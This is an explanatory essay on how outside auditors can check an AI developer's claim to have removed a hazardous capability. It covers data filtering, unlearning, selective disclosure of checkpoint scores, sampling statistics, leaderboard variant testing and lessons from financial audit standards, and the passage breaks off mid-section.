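# How much must be taken on trust when an AI developer controls the evidence that a hazardous capability was removed

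## What does a developer claim when it says a hazardous capability was removed?

Capability removal means making an AI model unable to do a hazardous task, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Claims of removal mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn from text on nearly every subject, including dangerous ones. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training text, or try to erase what the model learned from it, and then announce that the model lacks the capability. Outsiders seldom see the training text. An auditor, which here means any outside party that checks the claim, such as a firm, non-profit evaluator or public institute, usually works from data, model versions and test results that the developer chose to share.

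A developer's public claim to have removed a hazardous capability can be very short. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, devotes one sentence to it. The sentence says that OpenAI filtered the training text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of such filtering, cites similar statements from several large developers. It reports that none of these statements gives precise details of what the developer filtered, how, how much, or how it judged the result.

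### How a model picks up a capability

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion of them, in a file of roughly 61 gigabytes. In pretraining, a program gives the model a very large body of text, the corpus, split into fragments called tokens. The program compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments store information from the corpus in the weights, but nobody can tell whether a given fact is there just by reading the file.

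Developers continue training a model after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens, then trained them on 50 billion more, with a larger share of instructive and specialist text. Commercial developers also fine-tune on example answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Many also use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers took one pretrained checkpoint, trained a separate safety model from it, and then distilled that model and a second, more capable teacher into one model. A single product can therefore derive from several models, each with its own training data.

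### Three routes to removal, and refusal

The first route is data filtering, which removes hazardous text before the model is trained. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic did this. They used a small classifier model to score every document for harmfulness, dropped those above a chosen threshold, and pretrained a new model on the rest. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology, so someone has to decide how much of the ordinary material to give up.

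Unlearning is the attempt to erase knowledge from a model after training. The developer assembles a "forget" set of unwanted text and a "retain" set of harmless text. In one method that O'Brien and colleagues tested, further training preserves the model's internal activity on the retain set and pushes its activity on the forget set in an unrelated direction, to scramble what the model had stored. It is still unclear whether this removes the knowledge or only makes it hard to reach. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

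A developer can also build a narrow model, which learns from only one kind of data. Protein language models, for instance, train on protein sequences instead of web pages. Narrow models can still be harmful, and developers of biological models often filter their data as well. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such models whose developers left out large sets of viral data.

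Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the unsafe knowledge from its weights, as O'Brien notes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. A developer may still have good grounds for relying on refusal. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cites state-of-the-art refusal on hazardous chemistry and biology as a ground for release. That claim is about how the model responds to requests, so one can check it by making them. A removal claim is stronger because it must hold even when nothing restrains the model from answering.

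Published documents do not always distinguish between these things. Beam's developers list "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" among their safety work, but the filtering they describe covers duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and they leave tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Even when developers filter biology data, they may only reduce the amount. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that several biology-related datasets in the gpt-oss corpus were downsampled by a factor of about two, so about half the material remained.

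### From the raw corpus to the product

If a developer makes a proper removal claim based on filtering, the evidence for it is a chain of records, nearly all of which the developer makes or keeps.

| Link | Record | Who holds it | Who decides what an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | The documents and a list of their sources | Developer; others have copies of any public part | Developer |
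| Filter | Word lists, classifier, threshold, log of rejected documents | Developer | Developer |
| Filtered corpus | The retained documents | Developer | Developer |
| Training runs | Logs of the data and computing power that went into each stage | Developer; perhaps also the company that rents out the computers | Developer |
| Checkpoints | Saved weights | Developer | Developer |
| Tests | Questions, settings and the score of every run | Whoever ran the test | Developer for its own tests, the auditor for the auditor's |
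| Deployed model | Final weights and the software around them | Developer; for a downloadable model, anyone | Developer; for the weights of a downloadable model, nobody |

The entries in the third and fourth columns are nearly all alike because the developer's control is close to complete. That control matters more at some links than at others. O'Brien and colleagues designed a two-stage filter. A program first searches every document for terms from a list of suspect words. Documents with fewer than two such terms, nearly 92% of their pretraining corpus, go straight into training, and only the remainder goes to a classifier. An auditor who received only the classifier's scores would therefore know nothing about nine documents in ten. A developer can also have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A log of rejected documents is the best evidence of what a filter catches, but it is also a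 sorted collection of hazardous text.

Claims about training data are harder to assess when one model was distilled from another. Meta distilled its Muse Glimmer model (the student) from a larger one (the teacher), according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and released the weights for anyone to download. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) relays the observation that Meta withheld the training data and code. Outsiders can run any test they like on the weights, but they cannot see the text that either model learned from. If a developer in that position said that it had filtered the student's training data, the statement could be true even if the teacher, trained on unfiltered text, had passed on some of what the filter removed.

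In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor spends a few weeks querying several checkpoints and reads some internal documents and written statements about training. The auditor gets access to portions of the training data at the second level and to all of it at the third, which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026. Auditors therefore usually have no access to the training data, which is the most direct evidence for a claim about filtering.

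### An invented developer

The example used from here on is a fictional developer with a corpus of 400 million documents. That size is realistic, since O'Brien and colleagues put modern pretraining corpora at hundreds of millions of documents or more. The developer filters the corpus and says that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the retained documents are hazardous. It trains a model on them, saves ten checkpoints and gives each the same proxy test, which tests related knowledge instead of the hazardous task itself. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The developer shows the auditor one of the ten results, which is close to 25%, and announces that it has removed the capability.

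A rate of 1 in 100,000 sounds like purity. But the corpus is very large:

$$400{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 4{,}000.$$

So the claim can be true even if as many as 4,000 hazardous documents remain in the training text. The exact limit depends on how much the filter removed. If it removed 8.42% of the documents, as the stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' filters did in pretraining, about 366 million would remain and the limit would fall to about 3,660. A collection of biology papers widely used to study removal contains 24,453 documents, about six times the 4,000 in the example.

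A count of 4,000 remaining documents cannot show whether they are enough to give the model the capability, because it treats a passing mention and a detailed technical account as one document each. The documents might be 4,000 copies of the same useless page, or they might include the few dozen texts that matter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge does come from a small subset of the training documents. The count also depends on what the developer chose to call hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* adds that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise benign documents, and that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. But a small model might be trained on all 4,000 documents and learn very little from them.

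The proxy test comes closer to measuring capability, but it has its own weaknesses. Both O'Brien's team and Chen's team used WMDP, a benchmark of questions about biology and other fields that border on weapons work. The questions themselves are meant to be harmless. O'Brien and colleagues say that the biology part measures factual knowledge and does not evaluate the capability to do harm. They also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that part, so a score well above the 25% expected from guessing need not reflect any knowledge of biology. A score near 25% doesn't prove ignorance either, because a model that handles the multiple-choice format badly will score about the same.

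Percentages on such a test need care for another reason. Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut the harmful score by 33%, although accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. Both numbers are right. They counted only the part above guessing:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33.$$

The unfiltered model was not far above chance to begin with, so the test had little room to show a large effect.

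### What the auditor can vouch for

A developer that says "we removed the capability" makes several statements at once, and an auditor has to separate them. An assertion is one of these statements, specific enough to be tested on its own. "Fewer than 1 in 100,000 retained documents are hazardous" is an assertion about a corpus, and "this checkpoint scores close to 25%" is about a file of weights, so either could be true while the other is false.

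The auditor can test some assertions but accepts others without independent proof. A statement accepted in this way is a representation. Brundage and colleagues use the word for formal statements by company staff that certain facts hold, and at their lowest level of audit the auditor takes these largely at face value. Assurance is the justified confidence that the auditor's work gives to a reader of its report. Residual trust is the part of the conclusion that holds only if the unverified representations are true.

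If the auditor in the example obtains the one checkpoint and repeats the test with the same outcome, it can give assurance about that checkpoint's score. It cannot yet confirm that the developer trained the checkpoint on the filtered corpus, or that customers are using the same weights. Any conclusion about the product would therefore be conditional, and the conditions the auditor has to assume are the residual trust. Completeness, meaning that nothing relevant was left out of the records shown, is an especially easy condition to overlook because it doesn't appear in any document in the auditor's folder.

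### Deceit, selection and error

Evidence from a developer can mislead even when the auditor handles it well, and the remedy depends on the cause. The developer may lie, for example by inventing the 1-in-100,000 figure or handing over a checkpoint unrelated to the product. To guard against lying, an auditor needs evidence that the developer could not have made up or altered.

Selective disclosure involves no false statement. The one result in the example is genuine, but the other nine, which may have been worse, were not disclosed. The disclosed result might come from early in training, when the model was still guessing at everything, or it might be the latest, sent by a busy engineer who saw no reason to attach the rest. Selection can mislead without bad intent, and checking the disclosed result more carefully does not fix the problem. The auditor needs the full list of checkpoints and test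 runs. Real developers have much longer lists. Brundage and colleagues describe companies with many checkpoints, internal research models, preview versions and customer variants, any of which may be riskier than the one under audit.

A developer can also make an honest mistake, as Chen and colleagues documented in their own work. They had no labelled documents on which to compare their classifiers, so they had language models write some. The classifier that did best on these synthetic documents took too much compute to run over a whole corpus, so they used it as a second check after one that needed less. The two-step filter was meant to lower the trained model's score on the harmful-knowledge test, but it raised the score slightly. They guess that this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones. If they had stopped after the first comparison, they could have reported in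 good faith that the filter worked. Even full disclosure would not have shown an auditor the error, because finding it required training a model on the filtered text and measuring the result.

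## What can be inferred from evidence that the developer picked?

Suppose every document and score from the fictional developer is genuine. If an auditor draws its own documents at random, it can calculate how strongly a clean sample supports the developer's claim. An equally clean result supports the claim less strongly when the developer picks what the auditor sees, because the auditor must also allow for what the developer chose not to show.

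### What a clean random sample supports

The developer says that fewer than 1 in 100,000 retained documents are hazardous. To test this, the auditor draws *n* of them at random, reads them and finds nothing hazardous. Let *p* be the true share of hazardous documents. Each draw has a probability of 1 − *p* of missing them, so all *n* draws miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample so large that this would happen only 5% of the time if the true share were at the claimed limit:

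$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 documents with no hits.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can therefore rule out a rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

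The 95% confidence that goes with this rule means that if the claim were false, a sample of 300,000 would come up clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

A true claim can easily fail such a test. If the real rate is 1 in 200,000, half the claimed limit, the sample will contain 1.5 hazardous documents on average and will contain none only about 22% of the time. The auditor can use a plan that allows one hazardous document, which requires a sample of about 474,000. But it has to choose the plan before it starts, because extending the sample until the result looks acceptable is also a way of selecting evidence.

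Reading 300,000 documents at one minute each takes 5,000 hours, and reviewers working at that pace will miss things. If they recognise only a share *s* of the hazardous documents in front of them, each draw produces a hit with probability *ps*, and the requirement becomes

$$n \approx \frac{3}{ps}.$$

Reviewers who catch 80% need a sample of 375,000 documents, and those who catch half need 600,000. Software would be faster, but the developer's own classifier would be a poor choice. It has already passed every retained document that it scored, so its detection rate on those documents would be close to zero and no sample would be large enough.

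The auditor can estimate *s* by mixing known hazardous documents into the pile. If the reviewers catch all 100 of them, their miss rate is at most 3% by the same rule, which raises the required sample to about 309,000. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such limits makes the total more pessimistic than the 5% level implies, so this error is on the cautious side. A worse error would occur if the planted documents were easier to recognise than the ones the filter missed, because the auditor would then overestimate its reviewers and stop too early.

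The reliability of the calculation also depends on who draws the sample. If the developer hands over 300,000 documents and says that it drew them at random, the arithmetic is the same, but it now relies on the developer's claim that the draw was random.

### Documents missing from the list

To draw at random, an auditor needs a sampling frame, which is the list of items from which it takes the sample. The auditor can never draw a document that is missing from the list. Suppose that the developer's list omits 0.1% of its 400 million documents, and count all 400 million as retained to keep the numbers simple. Nothing in the sample limits how many of the 400,000 missing documents are hazardous. In the worst case all of them are, and the listed documents contain as many as the claim allows:

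$$400{,}000 + \frac{399{,}600{,}000}{100{,}000} = 400{,}000 + 3{,}996 \approx 404{,}000.$$

Without the gap, the worst case would be 4,000 hazardous documents. A larger sample reduces only the second term. Even if the auditor read every listed document and found nothing, as many as 400,000 hazardous documents could remain.

The worst case is unlikely, and the missing documents may be harmless, but the auditor would need evidence about them to say so, and a sample of the listed documents provides none. Even an innocent mistake could make the gap more worrying. If an engineer made the list before a late training stage with more specialist text, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, the list would omit text that is more likely to contain hazardous biology.

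A gap of 4,000 documents in the list, or 1 in 100,000, is enough to use up the developer's whole allowance. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the list that is at least as precise as the claim. Financial auditors face the same problem with transactions that a company never recorded, so they test its accounts for completeness.

### The lowest of ten scores

The developer also has ten checkpoints and shows the result of one. Suppose that each checkpoint would average 31% if someone repeated the proxy test many times, and that single results scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is about the scatter to expect from a test of 535 questions. If the scatter follows the normal bell curve and the ten results are independent, the lowest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the true score:

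$$31 - 1.54 \times 2 \approx 27.9.$$

The model's true score is six points above the 25% expected from blind guessing. By showing only the lowest result, the developer cuts the apparent margin to about three without changing the model at all. The effect grows with the number of results to choose from:

| Results to choose from | Average of the lowest | Chance that the lowest is under 27% |
|---|---|---|
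| 1 | 31.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 28.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 27.9% | 21% |
| 50 | 26.5% | 68% |

The independence assumption matters because checkpoints that answer the same questions tend to score high or low together, depending on how hard those questions happen to be. This makes the lowest of ten scores less extreme. If the scores share half of their variance, the lowest of ten averages 28.8%. Real differences between checkpoints have the opposite effect, since they give the developer a wider range of scores to choose from.

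An auditor that obtains the chosen checkpoint can test it again on fresh questions. If the low score was luck, the new score will on average be 31%. If the checkpoint really contains less of the tested knowledge than the others, the new score will also be low. Either way, the auditor will have a sound measurement of that checkpoint, but the product may be a different model.

A developer can also choose how to score a single checkpoint. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their own software for testing safety benchmarks and found errors that no reader could have seen in the reported numbers. For one model on one benchmark, the software could read only 44% of the answers and counted the rest as wrong. On a test of hazardous knowledge, the same bug would make a model appear to lack that knowledge. The study covers only two models and five benchmarks, so it can't show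 how common such errors are. But a developer with several scoring programs, some of them faulty, could in good faith pick the one whose output looked most sensible.

### How far a clean result should move an auditor

The effect of selection on belief is easier to see with a test that has only two outcomes. Call a result clean if the score falls below a threshold that the auditor set in advance. Suppose that a clean result has probability 0.95 if the capability is gone and 0.2 if it remains. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one possibility over the other, is

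$$\frac{0.95}{0.2} = 4.75.$$

The auditor multiplies its prior odds by this number to update its view. If it starts at even odds, a clean result on one test it specified beforehand raises the probability that the capability is gone from 50% to about 83%.

Now suppose that the developer ran ten such tests and shows one clean result. The auditor has learned only that at least one of the ten was clean:

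$$\frac{1 - 0.05^{10}}{1 - 0.8^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{0.893} \approx 1.12.$$

A developer whose model still has the capability would get at least one clean result in ten tries 89% of the time, so producing one is weak evidence that the capability was removed. An auditor who started out 50% confident of removal should move to about 53% after seeing that result.

These figures assume that the ten outcomes are independent, both when the capability is gone and when it remains. They also assume that each test has the same two probabilities and that the developer always shows a clean result if it has one. If the ten tests always passed or failed together, the developer would have no results to choose between, and the ratio would still be 4.75. Real tests probably fall in between, because tests that share questions or scoring code tend to err together.

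In practice the auditor may not know how many tests the developer ran. If it thinks one and ten are equally likely, and that the number is unrelated to whether the capability remains, the ratio is about 1.8. This uncertainty alone removes most of the value of the result, even if the developer ran only one test and was honest about it.

The auditor sees the same single clean result whether the other nine tests passed or failed. If the tests were independent, ten clean results would multiply the odds that the capability was removed by several million, though that figure shouldn't be taken literally because the tests could all miss the same problem. One clean result and nine failures would count overwhelmingly against the claim.

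### Why silence isn't always bad news

One reply, based on a well-known argument in economics, is that developers have a reason to disclose everything because outsiders will assume the worst about whatever is missing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may report or withhold each piece but may not misreport it, and he earns more when the buyer buys more. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument a year earlier.

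Suppose outsiders know that every developer has run a certain test of whether a hazardous capability was removed. A developer with the best possible result will publish it. Outsiders then think less of the silent developers, because none of them can have the best result. The developer with the second-best result now looks worse by staying silent than by publishing, so it publishes too. The same goes for the third-best result and so on, until only a developer with the worst result has nothing to gain from publishing. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, outsiders treat silence as a bad sign and developers disclose everything that matters.

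Milgrom's argument assumes that communication is costless and that the buyer can detect withholding. In effect, he says, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The auditor of a removal claim usually cannot verify that kind of completeness claim. Communication is often not costless either, because releasing a log of rejected documents would spread hazardous text. A developer's refusal to release the log is therefore weak evidence that its contents are unfavorable.

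The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a party with bad news can benefit from staying silent when outsiders cannot tell whether it has anything to disclose. Suppose that half of all developers have a conclusive test result, which is always correct, and half have none. Half of the results show that the capability was removed, and half show that it remains. Developers with good results publish them, so the silent group consists of the 50% of developers that have no result and the 25% that have a bad one. Only a third of the silent developers are hiding something. If the capability also remains in the models of half of the developers without a result, it remains in two-thirds of the silent group. Outsiders should therefore raise their estimate that a silent developer's model still has the capability from 50% to 67%, whereas in Milgrom's model they would raise it to 100%.

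*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same mechanism for a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive, and finds that the seller always withholds some information in equilibrium. An auditor of a removal claim is usually in the buyer's position, since it seldom knows how many checkpoints the developer saved or how often the developer tested them. Finding out which tests the developer ran would solve this problem, where more suspicion would not, because the auditor could then see which results were missing. Public registration of drug trials serves this purpose in medicine.

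Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. An auditor with a few weeks to review a long list of results is in a similar position, and can soundly make the same inference as long as it knows how many results are on the list.

### When a chosen sample helps

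Selection can even make evidence more informative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare an evaluator who sees a random observation with one who sees the highest of *k* observations and knows that someone selected it. Each observation is the true value plus random noise. If the noise in a random observation is at most *x* with probability *F*(*x*), the noise in the highest of *k* is at most *x* with probability *F*(*x*)ᵏ. Picking the highest raises the observation on average, which the evaluator can correct by subtracting the expected increase. It also changes how widely the observation scatters, which makes the evidence more informative if the scatter shrinks and less informative if it grows.

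The result depends on the shape of the noise:

- With normal noise the scatter shrinks, so the highest of *k* is more informative than a random draw. The same is true of the lowest.
- With exponential noise, which has a long tail of high values, the highest draw scatters more and is less informative.
- With noise from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, selection makes no difference. Here *F*(*x*) is exp(−e⁻ˣ), and raising it to the power *k* gives *F*(*x* − ln *k*), which is the same curve moved to the right.

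Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a larger *k* helps if the logarithm of −ln *F* is concave and hurts if it is convex. For the Gumbel distribution, that logarithm is a straight line, which is the boundary between the two cases.

The noise in the ten checkpoint scores was normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the lowest of ten such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. An auditor that knew this, and knew that the reported 27.9% was the lowest of ten, could add 3.1 points to get an estimate of 31%. That estimate would be about as accurate as the average of three random results, and therefore more accurate than a single random result. Seeing all ten scores would be better still, giving an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

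To make that correction, the auditor has to know how many results the developer chose from and the shape of the noise. If the developer chose from 50 results rather than ten, the right correction would be 4.5 points, and the auditor's estimate would be 1.4 points too low. Low scores on a multiple-choice test may well have a long tail, because the model mishandles the answer format in some runs, and a developer that picks the lowest score would then be picking the run most likely to have gone wrong. If the noise follows a mirror-image exponential distribution, with its long tail on the low side, the standard deviation of the lowest of ten results is about 25% larger than that of a single result.

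Finally, the correction assumes that all ten measurements are of the same underlying quantity. If the checkpoints differ in the knowledge they retain, the auditor would also need to know how widely their true scores vary. Even then, a good estimate of the average score could be wrong for the checkpoint that customers use.

Some examiners meet the conditions. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teaching posts, candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. The examiners set the number of subjects, so they know how much choice the candidate had. Di Tillio and colleagues also study an evaluator who cannot see *k* but can work out how many observations the other side would find worth collecting, given what each one costs. By that reasoning, an auditor should assume that the developer had many results to choose from, since rerunning a multiple-choice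 test costs little compared with training a model.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Evidence from Chatbot Arena shows that AI developers test many versions of a model and publish the result of one, although the evidence concerns general quality and not hazardous capabilities. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, and it turns the votes into a rating for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could privately test several unreleased variants there and publish the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models and 10 from Google, using match data they collected between January and March 2025. Counting variants on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total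 to 43.

They could not see the scores of those private variants, so they ran an experiment with models from Cohere, the company where several of them worked. They entered the same checkpoint twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so the researchers have a stake in the outcome, which they disclose.

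LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of the findings. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical checkpoints overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only the higher of two scores that differ by chance will tend to overstate its model's performance.

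LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains by choosing the best of many variants. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. That choice matters because the expected gain is proportional to the spread, just as the lowest of ten checkpoint scores was 1.54 standard deviations below the average. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes come in after release. Neither side has published the full set of private scores, which would settle how much developers gained in practice.

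LMArena also says that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is reasonable for a leaderboard if the developer releases the variant it tested. New votes can correct a lucky score, but they can't measure the model the public receives if they were cast for a different version. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 entry was not the version it had released to the public. LMArena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the entry was customised to please human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

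Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants a developer may test at once. The policy LMArena published in September 2025 does neither. Any developer may test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. LMArena does mark a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct a score that was inflated by luck, but readers still do not learn how many variants a developer tried.

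Outsiders could count Meta's variants only because another organisation ran the test and exposed the variants to public voting. A developer that tests ten checkpoints for hazardous knowledge on its own computers leaves no public record of them. It would also be looking for the lowest score instead of the highest. A low score is easier to produce by accident, because almost any fault in the test will lower the score.

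## How do financial auditors work when the company keeps the books?

A company writes its own accounts and keeps most of the invoices, contracts and ledgers behind them. Its financial auditor starts in much the same position as the auditor of a removal claim, but has a longer tradition to draw on. Two bodies write the best-known rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many other countries adopt with local changes.

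### Separate assertions, separate tests

*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's American standard on audit evidence, sorts the assertions a company makes in its accounts into five kinds: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. *Audit Evidence*, from Kenya's institute of accountants (ICPAK), follows the international scheme, which also lists accuracy and cut-off. Most of these assertions have a counterpart in the fictional developer's records.

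| Assertion | In a company's accounts | In the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The cash is in the bank; the sale took place | The filter ran; the tested checkpoint came from the stated training run |
| Completeness | No debt or sale is missing | The list of retained documents covers everything that went into training |
| Accuracy | The amount entered for a sale is right | The test score and the count of rejected documents are right |
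| Cut-off | Each sale appears in the year in which it took place | The records run up to the version on sale |
| Valuation | An asset is worth the stated amount | Documents labelled harmless are harmless |
| Rights and obligations | The company owns the asset | Of little use here, since ownership of a text doesn't affect what a model learns from it |
| Presentation and disclosure | The notes describe each item properly | "Removed" means removed, and not that the model refuses |

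Auditors also check cut-off, which means whether transactions are recorded in the right period. A company can inflate its results by entering January's sales in December, so auditors look closely at the days around the year end. For a model, the equivalent period is between the last documented checkpoint and the release, when a developer may add a round of training that the records don't cover. The PCAOB lets auditors use a different set of assertions if those assertions are sufficient to identify what could go wrong, so an auditor of AI models could write its own list and still follow the method.

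### From the record to the object, and back

To test existence, an auditor picks an item from the company's register, such as a machine, and goes to the factory to see it. To test completeness, the auditor picks a machine on the factory floor and looks for it in the register. Auditors call the first procedure vouching and the second tracing. Neither can replace the other, because the register won't lead an auditor to a machine that isn't in it.

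The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, states that an auditor looking for omitted items has to sample from a source that includes them. For example, the auditor can check payments made after the year end to find unpaid bills the company left out of its books, or start from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

Suppose a company owes money on 1,050 bills but records only 1,000. An auditor who checks all 1,000 learns nothing about the other 50. If the auditor instead picks 60 of the 1,050 payments at random from the following months' bank statements, there is about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missing bills. This works only if the company pays all its bills and does so from accounts the auditor can see.

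Companies usually want their assets to look large and their debts to look small. Auditors therefore worry most about whether the recorded assets exist and whether all the debts are recorded. Hazardous training data resembles a debt, since the developer looks better if some of it is missing from the records.

A claim about filtered data needs two tests. The auditor can sample documents from the developer's list to test whether the listed ones are clean. To test whether anything else went into training, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the storage system, contracts with data suppliers or bills for computing power, and check that each item leads to an entry on the list. The developer must not choose which of these records the auditor sees, because it could withhold the supplier contracts for data it left off the list.

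### Evidence that the company produced

Auditors can't avoid using the company's own records, so auditing standards set out how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. According to the PCAOB, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than from inside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through others, and when it is an original rather than a copy. More evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. By that rule, a developer with one doubtful test result doesn't improve its case much by sending nine more from the same software.

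When auditors rely on information that the company produced, the PCAOB requires them to test either whether the information is accurate and complete or the company's controls for ensuring that it is. The international standard, ISA 500, has a similar rule. Its Australian text, published by the AUASB, requires auditors to judge whether the information is reliable enough for their purposes and, where necessary, to obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete.

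Some documents start outside the company but reach the auditor through it, such as a supplier's invoice that the company forwards as a file. In 2024 the PCAOB added a paragraph requiring the auditor to find out where such a file came from and how the company handled it, and then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent changes. According to the PCAOB (2025), the paragraph applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 500 on 5 August, along with drafts of two related standards. Comments are due by 15 December, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final text. Until then the existing ISA 500 remains in force.

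Testing controls is attractive when there are too many items to check one by one, as with a corpus of 400 million documents. An auditor could examine who can add data to a training run, whether the system logs every addition and whether anyone can edit the log. But this works only if the controls exist and have been maintained. In most large companies, an internal audit department that reports to the board checks them throughout the year. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that assurance at the leading AI developers covers organisational controls. It mostly covers particular model capabilities and safeguards, along with security certificates. An outside auditor who wanted to rely on controls at such a developer would probably first have to ask the developer to set them up.

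A developer may also hire outside biologists to test its model and then offer their report as independent evidence. Financial auditors often face the same arrangement, such as when a company hires an engineer to value its mines. The PCAOB treats such a person as the company's specialist. The auditor must assess the specialist's qualifications and ties to the company, and must test any company data the specialist used. Even if the biologists are good and their report is careful, it still covers a checkpoint that the developer chose.

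Auditors find it useful to question a company's staff at every stage, but the PCAOB doesn't accept the answers alone as sufficient evidence for any important assertion.

### Asking an outsider

Auditors' standard way to reduce their dependence on the company is confirmation, which means writing to a bank, customer or supplier and asking what it knows. American auditors have had to confirm customers' debts since 1939. The PCAOB (2023) traces the rule to the fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, which reported invented inventories and customer debts. Its auditors used other procedures but not confirmation, and missed the fraud.

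The current American rules on confirmation are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor itself must choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. It must consider whether the person replying has a motive to mislead. If a reply goes to the company first, the auditor must ask for it again. Some auditors send requests through an online service, but they may not use one whose safeguards the company could override. For cash that a third party holds, the auditor must obtain a confirmation or look directly at the third party's records.

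The form of the question also matters. An auditor can write "our records show a balance of €5 million, do you agree?" or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that the blank form may give more reliable evidence, although fewer people answer because it takes more effort. Auditors can also ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, but this is not enough on its own because an unread letter looks the same as agreement.

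Even a perfect confirmation tests only the item named in the letter. The PCAOB warns that confirming recorded customer debts will not reveal unrecorded ones. To find a bank account that the company never mentioned, the auditor has to know which bank to ask and then ask it to list everything it holds for the company.

### Who picks the items

Under the sampling standards, the auditor chooses which items to test. The US standard-setter, the PCAOB, requires that every item in the population have a chance of being selected, and the AUASB's version of ISA 530 includes the same condition in its definition of sampling.

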